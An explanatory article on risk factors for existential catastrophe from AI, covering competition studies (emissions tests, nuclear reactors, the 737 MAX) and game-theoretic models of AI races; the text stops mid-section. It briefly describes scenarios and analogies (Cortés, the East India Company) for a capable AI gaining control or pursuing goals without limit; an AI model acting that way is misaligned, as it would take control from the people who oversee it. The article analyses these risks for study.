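# Evidence from outside AI for risk factors in existential risk from AI

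## What is a risk factor, and why look for evidence outside AI?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or some other loss from which humanity never recovers. No AI system has done this, so people who argue about what would make it more likely draw heavily on studies of industrial safety, scientific races, arms races, dictatorships, oil states, accidents and regulation. They argue that because some condition, such as fierce competition or weak oversight, made things go worse elsewhere, it would make AI more dangerous too. Such a condition is usually called a risk factor.

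The philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord also included a ruined world whose survivors could never again be more than foragers, and a totalitarian "world in chains". All of these outcomes are permanent. A permanent loss of control over humanity's future would also count, whether control passed to a government, a company or AI systems.

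A risk factor raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without being one. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) restates Ord's definition and includes conditions that weaken humanity's ability to respond. The standard example is a war between great powers. Such a war would not necessarily kill everyone, but it could push governments to build and use weapons that might. The word "risk" causes some confusion because, as *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) notes, writers use it for an unwanted event, the event's cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. A risk factor is a cause, and it raises risk in the sense of probability.

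### How much does a factor contribute?

Epidemiologists ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord puts the same sort of question to existential risk. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a podcast interview, he imagines a button that removes one factor and leaves the rest of the world as it is. The factor's contribution is the total probability of existential catastrophe now, minus the total probability after someone has pressed the button. Few of the factors that people propose for AI could vanish altogether (nobody expects companies to stop competing), so the useful comparison is with the lowest level to which anyone could bring the factor:

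contribution = probability of catastrophe with the factor at its present level − probability of catastrophe with the factor at its lowest achievable level

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century is 10%, and that it would be 7% if competition between AI companies were as mild as anyone could make it. Competition then contributes 3 percentage points. Suppose also that better oversight alone would lower the chance from 10% to 6%, so weak oversight contributes 4 points, and that both changes together would lower it to 5%. The contributions add up to 7 points, but making both changes removes only 5, because 2 points of risk are counted twice. That risk exists only when competition and weak oversight occur together, so removing either one removes it. Ord says in the interview that risk factors overlap and that nobody should expect their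 contributions to add up neatly.

He estimates that removing the threat of great-power war would eliminate about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century. He puts that risk at one in six, so the war's contribution is one in sixty, or a little under 2 percentage points. For climate change as a risk factor, he guesses between 0.1% and 1%. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, a 2022 forum post by the pseudonymous writer poppinfresh, reaches 1% to 2% for great-power war before 2100 by splitting the factor into causal pathways and assigning a probability to each step. The agreement between the two estimates for war is weak evidence that they are right, because poppinfresh expects some of the inputs to change tenfold with further research. The 2022 estimate also omits the pathway most directly relevant to AI, tension short of war, because it was too uncertain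 to model. Such tension could block cooperation and speed up dangerous technology, but it might also reduce risk, for instance by encouraging governments to develop defences.

In the book, in a passage that *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* reproduces, Ord instead asks how much risk would disappear "if you knew that the great powers would not go to war". Somebody who learned that the great powers would keep the peace for a century would also have learned something about the quality of their leaders, and good leaders might lower the risk from AI in other ways. The question in the book could therefore get a larger answer than the interview's question about pressing a button. Ord makes a related distinction for climate change in *The Precipice Revisited*, a later update, where he says that lower emissions reduced the risk, whereas better estimates of how strongly the climate responds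 to carbon only showed that the risk had been lower all along. The button is the right test for anyone deciding what to do about AI, because changing a sign of danger doesn't reduce the risk unless the sign is also a cause.

### Why the direct evidence is missing

Humanity's long survival is evidence that the risk of extinction from natural causes is low. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. Ord concludes in the 80,000 Hours interview that natural risk must be below roughly one in 2,000 per century. Dangers that people create are too new for this argument. Ord adds that when a technology gives a hundred times as many people the ability to do something terrible, the good behaviour of the few who had it before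 is very little evidence of how the rest will behave.

That leaves judgement, which is hard to check when it concerns existential risk. Four authors wrote *A critique of The Precipice* as a red-teaming exercise (a deliberate attempt to find faults). It objects that forecasters of unprecedented events have only indirect data and almost no feedback on whether they were right. The four could not agree whether unreliable numbers are better than none. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* asks how anyone could estimate a factor's causal effect with little or no precedent.

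Evidence from outside AI can partly show whether something is a risk factor for existential catastrophe. Take the claim that competition between AI companies raises the probability of existential catastrophe. This claim has at least two links: competition leads companies to take less care, and taking less care leads to catastrophe. Economists can study the first link in any industry with competitors and accidents, but nobody has observed the second. Outside findings can therefore replace some of the guesswork about how people, companies and governments respond to pressure. They cannot supply a probability of catastrophe, because that would still require guessing the second link.

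### Statistical findings, case studies and analogies

Statistical findings come from comparing many cases. The usual problem is confounding, where something else influences both the suspected cause and the harm. For example, factories with many competitors might have more accidents because long-established industries have both more competitors and older machines, and the older machines cause the accidents. Researchers can adjust directly for a difference like machine age only if somebody measured it.

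An experimenter would settle the matter by assigning competition to factories at random. Researchers can't do this with whole industries, let alone dictatorships, so they look for an outside event or rule that comes close to random assignment, which they call a natural experiment. Suppose a government opens half its provinces to new firms this year and the other half five years later, in an order unrelated to safety. Over those five years, yearly accidents rise from 100 to 140 in the provinces opened first and from 100 to 110 in the others (these figures are also invented). The others show roughly what would have happened without the new firms, so the estimated effect of the new firms is 30 extra accidents a year. This assumes that accidents would otherwise have risen by the same amount in both groups. The estimate is also specific to those provinces in those years, and applying it elsewhere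 requires a further argument.

A case study follows one event closely and can reveal a mechanism that nobody had thought to count. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, but according to Ord no one thought of nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, until 1982 or 1983. The case shows that people can have a weapon for nearly four decades before they notice one of the ways it might destroy them, but one case cannot show how often this happens. Researchers also tend to study disasters, so they overlook organisations that had the same flaws but no disaster.

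To draw an analogy is to make the weakest claim, that two situations are alike in some respect. Analogies are common in arguments about AI. Hernán Cortés led a small expedition and defeated the far more numerous Aztecs. The East India Company began as a trading firm and ended as the ruler of much of India. A tumour redirects the body's blood supply to feed its own growth. Each example is used to suggest that a sufficiently capable AI system could gain control in a similar way. Dozens more would be easy to find but would add little, because nobody has counted the expeditions that failed or the trading firms that never became rulers. An analogy is useful when it suggests a mechanism that researchers can then look for.

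### The factors people have proposed

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, name competitive races and accident-prone organisations among the main sources of danger. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments may stop serving citizens whose work they no longer need. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, emphasises concentrated power. Ord's update describes how the race between AI laboratories became a race between the largest companies on Earth in 2023, with the danger that each cuts corners on safety to finish first.

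Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen look at the opposite direction, treating AI as the risk factor. They argue that systems already in use shift power between states, between states and companies, and between states and their citizens, and that these shifts raise several existential risks. The two directions can form a loop. If AI makes governments feel that they are in an arms race, they may take fewer precautions with AI.

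| Proposed factor | Home domain | Who has proposed it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for customers that erodes safety | Industrial and product safety | Hendrycks and colleagues; Ord |
| Races to be first | Scientific priority races | Ord; Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen |
| Military rivalry between states | Arms races and nuclear weapons | Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen; poppinfresh |
| Unchecked power | Dictatorships | Bales; Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen |
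| Rulers who need their people less | Oil states | Kulveit and colleagues |
| Organisations that mishandle known dangers | Accident research | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Regulators that act late or weakly | Regulation | Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen |

Someone who proposes a risk factor for AI claims less than someone who applies a finding to AI from its home domain (the field in which researchers made the finding). For example, when Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen warn of an "AI cold war dynamic", they call it conceivable.

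### Four tests

Almost anything can be called a risk factor. Ord's candidates include economic stagnation, environmental collapse and a breakdown of the international order. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he calls the idea dangerous because people can use it to justify work on whatever they already cared about. Claims about risk factors for AI therefore need to meet some standard, and we can use four questions to assess them.

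1. Does the factor cause the harm in its home domain? A correlation with an obvious confounder fails. A good natural experiment is the best evidence on offer.
2. Do the studies agree, and how large is the effect? A factor can be perfectly real and raise accidents by 1%.
3. Is the same mechanism present in AI? A shared word such as "race" is not enough. If competition made some industry less safe because its customers could not judge safety, the thing to find out is whether customers for AI can.
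4. Could the harm grow from limited and recoverable to existential?

Sections 2 to 8 each take one factor and end with a verdict on the first two tests. Section 9 covers the other two, which concern AI itself, but the fourth needs some explanation now because it involves the very wide gap between existential catastrophe and the harms in outside studies, all of which left survivors. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) counts several million deaths as a catastrophe and treats existential risks as a small class within the catastrophic ones. The Second World War killed about 75 million people, or 3% of the world's population, by poppinfresh's figures, so a war that caused extinction would have to be some thirty times as severe. Deaths are also an imperfect measure of severity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) separates recoverable disruption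 from irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction, and a permanent dictatorship could belong with the latter three while killing comparatively few people.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that smaller harms from AI could lead to an existential catastrophe by wearing down a society's resilience until a shock it would once have survived makes it collapse permanently. She contrasts this with the decisive view, in which the catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Bales proposes a related model in which AI causes several distinct harms, the harms interact so that together they are much worse than the sum of their separate effects, and the total is large enough to be a catastrophe. He assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent pursues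 its goals without limit, so the model does not depend on an AI takeover. He claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately leaves aside ways in which AI might help, such as better defences against cyberattack.

Ord is sceptical of arguments that need several things to go wrong together. If two independent events each have a one in a hundred chance of happening, both will happen only one time in ten thousand, so the combination adds very little risk unless the events are correlated. Independence is a poor assumption for the harms Bales describes, because AI causes all of them, but nobody has measured how strongly they would be correlated.

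## Do firms that compete for customers become less safe?

Many writers, including Ord and Hendrycks et al., expect competition between AI companies to erode safety. They reason that safety work costs money and delays products, so a careful company loses business to a careless one and must either become careless too or shrink. Economists call this a race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers its standards because its rivals do or because it expects them to.

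The argument for the opposite conclusion is equally simple. Nobody wants to die in a plane crash, so an airline that has crashes should lose passengers to airlines that don't, and competition should make flying safer. Neither argument can be right for every industry. Researchers have tested them in a few industries where they could measure both competition and some kind of harm.

### When customers want corners cut

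The best evidence for a race to the bottom comes from car emissions tests in New York State. The state licenses private businesses, mainly repair shops, petrol stations and car dealers, to run the tests. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests that 11,423 facilities carried out between 2007 and 2010.

Car owners want a lenient test because a failed car needs repairs, and they may have to spend $450 before the state will grant a one-year exemption. Most of the pollution from a car that wrongly passes harms other people. The garage also has a reason to be lenient. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can't win customers by charging less. It earns far more from later repairs than from the test. A 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee needed over $2,200 of service and repairs a year, and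 garages typically keep about half of such a bill after direct costs. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

Cheating is fairly easy. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer, and a mechanic can erase the codes just beforehand. But erasing them also resets several "readiness indicators", which become ready again only after a lot of driving. A car with too many unset indicators fails.

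Bennett and colleagues measured competition by counting the other facilities within 0.2 miles of each garage, or about two city blocks. The average was 1.6. Each additional neighbour raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points after adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the local area, compared with 0.07 before any adjustment. Only 7% of cars failed, so with each additional neighbour, garages passed roughly one more in every hundred of the cars that should have failed. The first neighbour had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until about the sixth.

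Garages choose where to open, so a garage in a dense cluster may differ from an isolated one in ways that have nothing to do with competition. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked for garages and cars that competition should not affect. Some 442 facilities test only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars or a university's vans, so they have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby garages. Owners of luxury cars seldom switch garages, and extra rivals made almost no difference to those cars' results either.

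The most persuasive comparison is between older and newer cars. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two unset readiness indicators, while cars from 2001 onwards could have only one, so erasing the codes worked better on the older cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones. There would be no obvious reason for this difference if garages with many rivals simply had cleaner cars to test. The comparison is imperfect because it groups all the older cars together and they fail more often anyway. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove competition caused the leniency.

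New garages responded to rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones, so they appear to have led the decline in standards. They badly needed customers, as 40% of them closed within a year and another 34% in the year after.

The researchers estimate that about 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles. They suggest that the extra pollution equalled that of a million additional cars, but this assumes that the wrongly passed cars were among the very worst polluters. Nearby rivals explain only part of the cheating. Earlier studies, mostly of an older kind of test, estimated that garages fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail. A garage with no rival nearby still wants to keep its customers, who can drive further to another garage.

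Competition had a similar effect on credit ratings. Bond issuers pay agencies to rate their bonds, much as car owners pay for their own inspections, and in both cases the judgement is supposed to protect other people. Becker and Milbourn, whose 2011 study Bennett and colleagues cite, found that ratings rose when a third agency entered the market.

Investors can also push companies to take less care. When eBay missed analysts' earnings forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent, its share price fell 22%. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, matched companies' accounts to injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. Companies that met or only just beat analysts' forecasts had higher injury rates than those that missed or comfortably beat them. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings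 Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), they put the difference at roughly 12%.

Companies that only just meet a forecast are the most likely to have strained to reach it. Among these companies, injury rates were higher at those that had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and at those where each employee was producing more. Companies that comfortably beat their forecasts didn't have high injury rates. People who work longer hours have more accidents, so if busy periods explained the injuries without any pressure from investors, one would expect these companies to have high rates too.

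This is still a correlation, and it concerns pressure from shareholders, which monopolies can face too. It supports one step in the argument about competition, that managers who need to save money this quarter take less care when the consequences of an accident come later and fall mostly on others. Consistent with this explanation, the link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and in companies with large government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record.

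### When an accident costs the owner money

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) found that American nuclear reactors became safer after utilities sold them to companies that had to compete. Competition seems especially dangerous in nuclear power, and some policymakers had feared that the new owners would ignore safety. Utilities traditionally owned the country's reactors, and regulators set electricity prices that covered the utilities' costs. After states restructured their electricity markets in the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities sold about half of the reactors to independent companies, which had to sell power at market prices.

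She used a method called difference-in-differences, which is the same method as in the invented example of provinces and new firms in the previous section. Comparing the sold reactors before and after their sale would not be enough, because reactors everywhere might have been getting safer. Comparing sold reactors with unsold ones would not be enough either, because the two groups might have differed from the start. Difference-in-differences deals with both problems by comparing the changes:

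effect of the sales = (accidents at sold reactors after − before) − (accidents at unsold reactors after − before)

Suppose the sold reactors went from 1.0 emergency shutdowns a year to 0.5, and the unsold reactors from 0.9 to 0.6 (these numbers are invented). The sold reactors improved by 0.5 and the others by 0.3, so the estimated effect of the sales is 0.2 fewer shutdowns per reactor per year. It doesn't matter that the sold reactors started out slightly worse. As with the provinces, the estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales. This is somewhat doubtful because states often changed several things about their electricity markets around the same time. Hausman adjusted for nationwide trends and for differences in the plants' size and technology.

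Hausman looked at unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction (initiating events), fires, the regulator's more serious enforcement actions, and workers' exposure to radiation. In an article for the London School of Economics, she reports that all of these fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. In her 2011 working paper of the same title, she concluded more cautiously that safety did not deteriorate and in some cases improved.

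Hausman's explanation is that competition made outages expensive. A reactor costs a lot to build but little to run, so its owner wants to run it all the time. Suppose a reactor produces 1,000 megawatts and each megawatt-hour sells for $20 more than it costs to generate (these figures are also invented). A day's shutdown then costs the owner $480,000 in lost profit, and a month's shutdown costs over $14 million, before any repairs. A utility whose regulated price covered its costs had less to lose from a shutdown. Davis and Wolfram, whom Hausman cites, found that the sold plants increased their generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year in total. Hausman hypothesizes that better maintenance explains both the extra generation and the fall in accidents.

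The explanation also suggests a weakness in the evidence. A profit-seeking owner would try to prevent emergency shutdowns because they interrupt production, so fewer shutdowns do not show that owners took equal care over dangers that would never interrupt it.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, raised problems with the data and methods in this line of research. After correcting these problems, they found that the sales had a much smaller and less statistically significant effect on initiating events. The effect was not significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded in a two-page *Comment* in the same volume of the journal.

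An average improvement that depends on two particular years is weak evidence that competition makes reactors safer. Lei and Tsai's results also don't support the original worry that competition would make reactors more dangerous. The most defensible conclusion is that selling the reactors did no harm large enough for these studies to detect. There were so few accidents that the studies could have missed a small increase in danger.

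An increase in the risk of very rare accidents could also have gone unnoticed. Hausman warns that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. She assumes that plants with fewer minor events are also less likely to have a major one, which is reasonable but hard to check. For example, if an owner maintained everything that affects daily output but neglected a backup system needed once in a thousand years, minor events would decline while the risk of a meltdown rose.

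She also says that her result requires a strong regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Otherwise, a dangerous reactor could keep selling electricity, and its owner would lose nothing until something broke. Owners have limited liability for a catastrophic accident, so they have too little reason of their own to prevent one. An owner who expects to close a plant soon may also skip repairs, because they have few future profits to protect. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) offers some further evidence that regulators matter: American reactors that had longer reviews before receiving an operating licence went on to have fewer reportable safety events, even after many statistical adjustments. Reviewers may have spent longer on certain kinds of plant, but if those were the worrying ones, the study would understate the benefit of a long review.

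### Airlines and the Boeing 737 MAX

Nuclear reactors face competition, but households do not choose a reactor by its safety record. Airlines are closer to ordinary companies competing for customers. Their profit margins are thin, and passengers can switch to another airline or stay at home.

Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) examined whether competition was pushing the aviation industry to adopt AI before it was safe, using interviews with practitioners and a review of how companies were using automation. According to Abhishek Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), Hunt found little evidence that competitive pressure would overwhelm safety, and described a gentle race to the top on safety. Companies were using AI to plan routes and predict when parts would need maintenance, rather than giving it full control of an aircraft. They invested in testing voluntarily and were open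 about their mistakes. Military aviation was even more conservative.

Part of the reason is that a crash makes people afraid to fly with any airline, so each company suffers from its rivals' accidents and has a reason to help prevent them. For the same reason, the industry discourages companies from advertising their safety, so passengers hear very little about which planes are safer. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected and Airbus withdrew it.

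Airlines have an excellent safety record. A passenger's risk of dying on a US airline is less than 1 in 98 million, according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025). It also describes how people throughout the aviation system can report dangers anonymously and without punishment. Analysts then look for patterns in the reports before an accident happens. Competition doesn't deserve all the credit for this record, because airlines are also strictly regulated. Hunt's interviews are also limited as evidence, because people who work in aviation have good reason to believe, and to tell an interviewer, that their industry puts safety first.

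The Boeing 737 MAX is a counterexample. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down. Boeing had developed the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, the A320neo, and had promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need expensive simulator training. Boeing's customers, the airlines, wanted to avoid that expense, just as car owners in New York wanted to avoid repairs.

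Gupta's summary treats the crashes as a reason for manufacturers to be careful, since they led to huge fines, lost contracts and lasting damage to Boeing's reputation. They probably have given manufacturers such a reason since 2019. But Boeing already knew that crashes were ruinous, and that did not prevent these two. A company can have strong reasons to avoid an accident and still misjudge how likely it is, especially when weighing a certain saving against a possible accident. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX only after the second crash.

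The 737 MAX crashes show that the industry's protections can fail, and they weaken any argument that the cost of a disaster is enough to keep companies careful. But one aircraft cannot show that competition generally makes aviation less safe. Boeing and Airbus had competed for decades while flying became much safer, and Boeing might have made the same mistakes without a rival.

### Does competition change how people behave?

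All of these studies have trouble separating the effects of competition from those of other features of an industry. Laboratory experiments can separate them by randomly assigning people to compete or not. In a well-known experiment, people were less willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. Later experiments with other designs gave conflicting results.

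Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tried to settle the question by running many different experiments at once. They invited research teams to design an online experiment in which some participants competed and others didn't. They picked 50 of the 95 submitted designs at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. They randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the experiments, about 400 to each. They ran and reported every experiment, which prevented selective publication of striking results.

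In one experiment, participants solved puzzles, reported their own scores and received 10 pence per correct answer. Those in the competitive group could also win 70 pence by reporting a higher score than another participant. The researchers measured how much people exaggerated. In another experiment, people competed for a £10 prize at positioning sliders on a screen, then said how much of a separate 50 pence they would give to charity.

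Overall, competition made people behave slightly worse. The average effect was −0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person from the group that didn't compete would behave better than a random person from the competitive group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. The true effect may be even smaller, because dropout rates differed noticeably between the two groups in four of the experiments. Adjusting for this shrinks the estimate to −0.066.

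The results also varied between designs by much more than chance would explain. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.17, which implies that competition would make people behave better in roughly three designs out of ten. The researchers could not find out why the effects varied. They found no clear sign that competition did more damage in the 26 designs where cheating helped people win, but they caution that they had too few designs to detect a difference reliably.

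The participants were strangers competing online for small sums, and nobody's life depended on what they did. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how engineers behave when their employer might go bankrupt. But they are evidence against the idea that competition reliably corrupts people, and they give a reason not to rely on any single experiment, whatever its result.

### What separates the good cases from the bad

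The biggest difference between the garages and the reactors is who was harmed by carelessness. A garage that passed a dirty car gained a loyal customer while people living nearby breathed the fumes, but a reactor owner who neglected maintenance risked losing millions of dollars in sales. Workers' injuries were an intermediate case, and financial pressure had less effect on them where unions, compensation rules or government contracts made injuries expensive for the employer.

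Customers' ability to see how safe a product is also matters, though perhaps less than one would expect, because better-informed customers reduce harm only if they are among the people who would suffer it. Airline passengers care about safety but could not have inspected the software in the 737 MAX. The garages' customers could easily see how lenient a test was, and that made things worse because they wanted leniency.

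Regulators can make up for both problems by stopping a dangerous operation, which makes danger costly for the owner even when customers know nothing about it. This works only if regulators notice the danger. New York's regulator made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of inspection facilities in 2010. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, out of more than 11,000 facilities, but cheating was probably far more common. Reactors are easier to watch because there are fewer of them and an emergency shutdown is hard to hide. Even when regulators notice a danger, they may act too late or come to serve the companies they oversee.

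These distinctions come from a handful of industries, and it is easy to find a pattern after seeing the results. A better test would be to use them to predict how competition affects safety in another industry, and then check the prediction.

For now, the claim that competition causes harm passes the first of the four tests only for some industries. The garages provide good evidence, though not proof, and there is no general rule that competitive firms are less safe. The claim does poorly on the second test, because the studies disagree about the direction of the effect and most of the measured effects are small. Anyone who applies it to AI companies therefore needs to show that those companies are more like the garages than the reactors. The firms in these studies expected to keep competing for customers, so they had a reputation to protect. A race in which the winner takes nearly everything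 may be more dangerous.

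## Do races to be first lead people to skip safety work?

In a priority race, most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first, and a team that finishes a week later may get little for years of work. A company in an ordinary market that runs a month-long safety test loses roughly a month of sales and can win other customers later, but in a priority race it could lose the whole prize if a rival finishes during that month. Concern for its reputation also does less to keep the company careful, because one win may settle the contest for good.

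Many people who write about AI think the leading companies are in a race of this kind to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the winner of an ordinary patent race gains only market share, whereas whoever reached AGI first would dominate everyone else militarily, politically and economically. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a 2024 warning from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently. A company that was slightly ahead might keep pulling away, partly because AI can help with AI research.

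All of this is a forecast. For now, AI companies compete for overlapping groups of customers, much as airlines do, and the runners-up still earn money. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may be overestimating the benefit of winning. But a company that believes it is in a priority race has the same reason to hurry even if it is wrong.

### A simple model of an AI race

Economists have modelled patent races since around 1980, but in those models nobody's research endangers anyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race in which research can endanger others, and later work on AI races often starts from this model.

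Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI is safe, so if the winner takes care of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. When no team knows anybody's skill, including its own, the result is:

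chance of disaster = 1 − μ / (e × n)

Here n is the number of teams. Skill is spread evenly between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing to a rival whose AI is safe. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind at all, and a team with e = 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If μ is at least e × n, every team takes complete care and the chance of disaster is zero.

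With two teams and both μ and e set to 0.8 (values chosen only for illustration), the formula gives a 50% chance of disaster, with both teams choosing care of 0.5. Neither team would gain by changing its level of care. If one team reduces its care by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.0125. Winning is worth 0.4 more to it than losing, because the winner's AI has a 50% chance of being safe and the team's enmity is 0.8. The expected gain is therefore 0.0125 × 0.4, or 0.005. But the reduction also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster if this team wins, which happens half the time, so the expected loss is also 0.005.

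With four teams, the chance of disaster rises to 75%. Cutting corners helps each team as much as before, but each now wins only a quarter of the time, so its own carelessness harms it less often. Reducing enmity lowers the chance of disaster. If the two original teams minded losing half as much, they would take complete care.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about the teams' skills makes the race more dangerous. In the same example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 70% if each team learns its own skill, and to 67% if every team learns the skill of all the teams. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and so does a leader who knows that a rival is close behind.

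The model assumes that carelessness helps a team win. It can therefore show only how careless people would be if that were true, not that racing makes people careless.

### Racing towards something nobody wants

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper led from the University of Chicago, examines how companies would divide limited money and computing power between reaching AGI sooner and making it safe. If the same total resources are split among more companies, each company spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

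They also find that a company can expect to benefit from reaching AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical market size. Above that size, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but the companies race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

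A simplified example with two companies and invented numbers shows how this can happen. Winning safely is worth 10, losing to a safe rival is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth -20 to each company. If both race, they neglect safety and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. A company working alone can be more careful, so the chance is 30%.

| | B races | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | A gets −5, B gets −5 | A gets +1, B gets −6 |
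| **A stays out** | A gets −6, B gets +1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If both companies race, each has a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe and then an even chance of winning the prize of 10, for an expected gain of 3. The danger subtracts 8 from each company's expected payoff, leaving −5. If only one company develops AGI, it gets 7 − 6 = +1 and the other gets −6. Company A therefore does better by racing whether B races (−5 instead of −6) or stays out (+1 instead of 0), and the same is true of B. So both race and end up with −5, although both could have had 0 by staying out. Even a company that was certain to win the two-company race would expect to lose by it, because its expected gain would be 6 (60% of 10) and the danger would subtract 8. The critical market size in this example is therefore between one company and two.

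The result depends heavily on how much danger a company removes by dropping out. In the table, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 40% to 30% if A drops out. If it fell below 25%, A would lose less than 5 by dropping out, so dropping out would be its better choice.

The table also assumes that B's choice doesn't depend on A's. *Against racing to AGI* disputes this, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If B copied A, A would be choosing between −5 and 0, and should stay out. One of the main points in dispute is therefore how strongly rivals respond to each other. UChicago Harris reports that in the Chicago model, a company that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, which could leave everyone better off. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that rivals slow down only part of the way, so one company's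 restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company's technology gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, the companies can only end up racing. If it is high, full-speed racing can't last, and the leader pauses until safety catches up. At levels in between, either pattern can last. A danger that would destroy the winner's profits can therefore stop a race, but only if the companies recognise how large it is.

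In this model, restraint is easier to sustain when companies can see each other's progress, because a company that can hide its progress for a while can build up a lead before its rival reacts. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of care once and can't respond to one another, so they can use information only to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. The two models therefore have opposite implications for openness, and the better guide is whichever more accurately describes companies' ability to react.

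Gan models how racing affects the speed of AI development and the chance of catastrophe. In his main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a shared limit on research, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions rather than findings. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set his model's parameters so that racing companies would move at that speed. He describes the numbers as illustrative.

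More usefully, he separates two causes of haste. A company may hurry because it wants the prize, or because most of the danger it creates falls on others. The prize accounts for about 65% of the extra chance of catastrophe in the main scenario, and 44% in one where full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. A priority race would therefore be worse than companies merely ignoring the harm they do to others, but how much worse depends on the inputs.

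### Are more competitors always worse?

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) finds that adding competitors can make everyone more careful, and that two can be the worst number of rivals. The Chicago paper, which Polborn co-wrote a year later, reaches the opposite conclusion.

In his model, each player decides how few restrictions to put on a technology. Fewer restrictions make it more powerful, but below some unknown level of restriction, it causes a catastrophe. The least restricted version determines the danger for everyone, so a player who is more careful than the most reckless one gives up power without making anyone safer. All the players therefore end up equally reckless, and how reckless they are depends only on the player who most wants to win.

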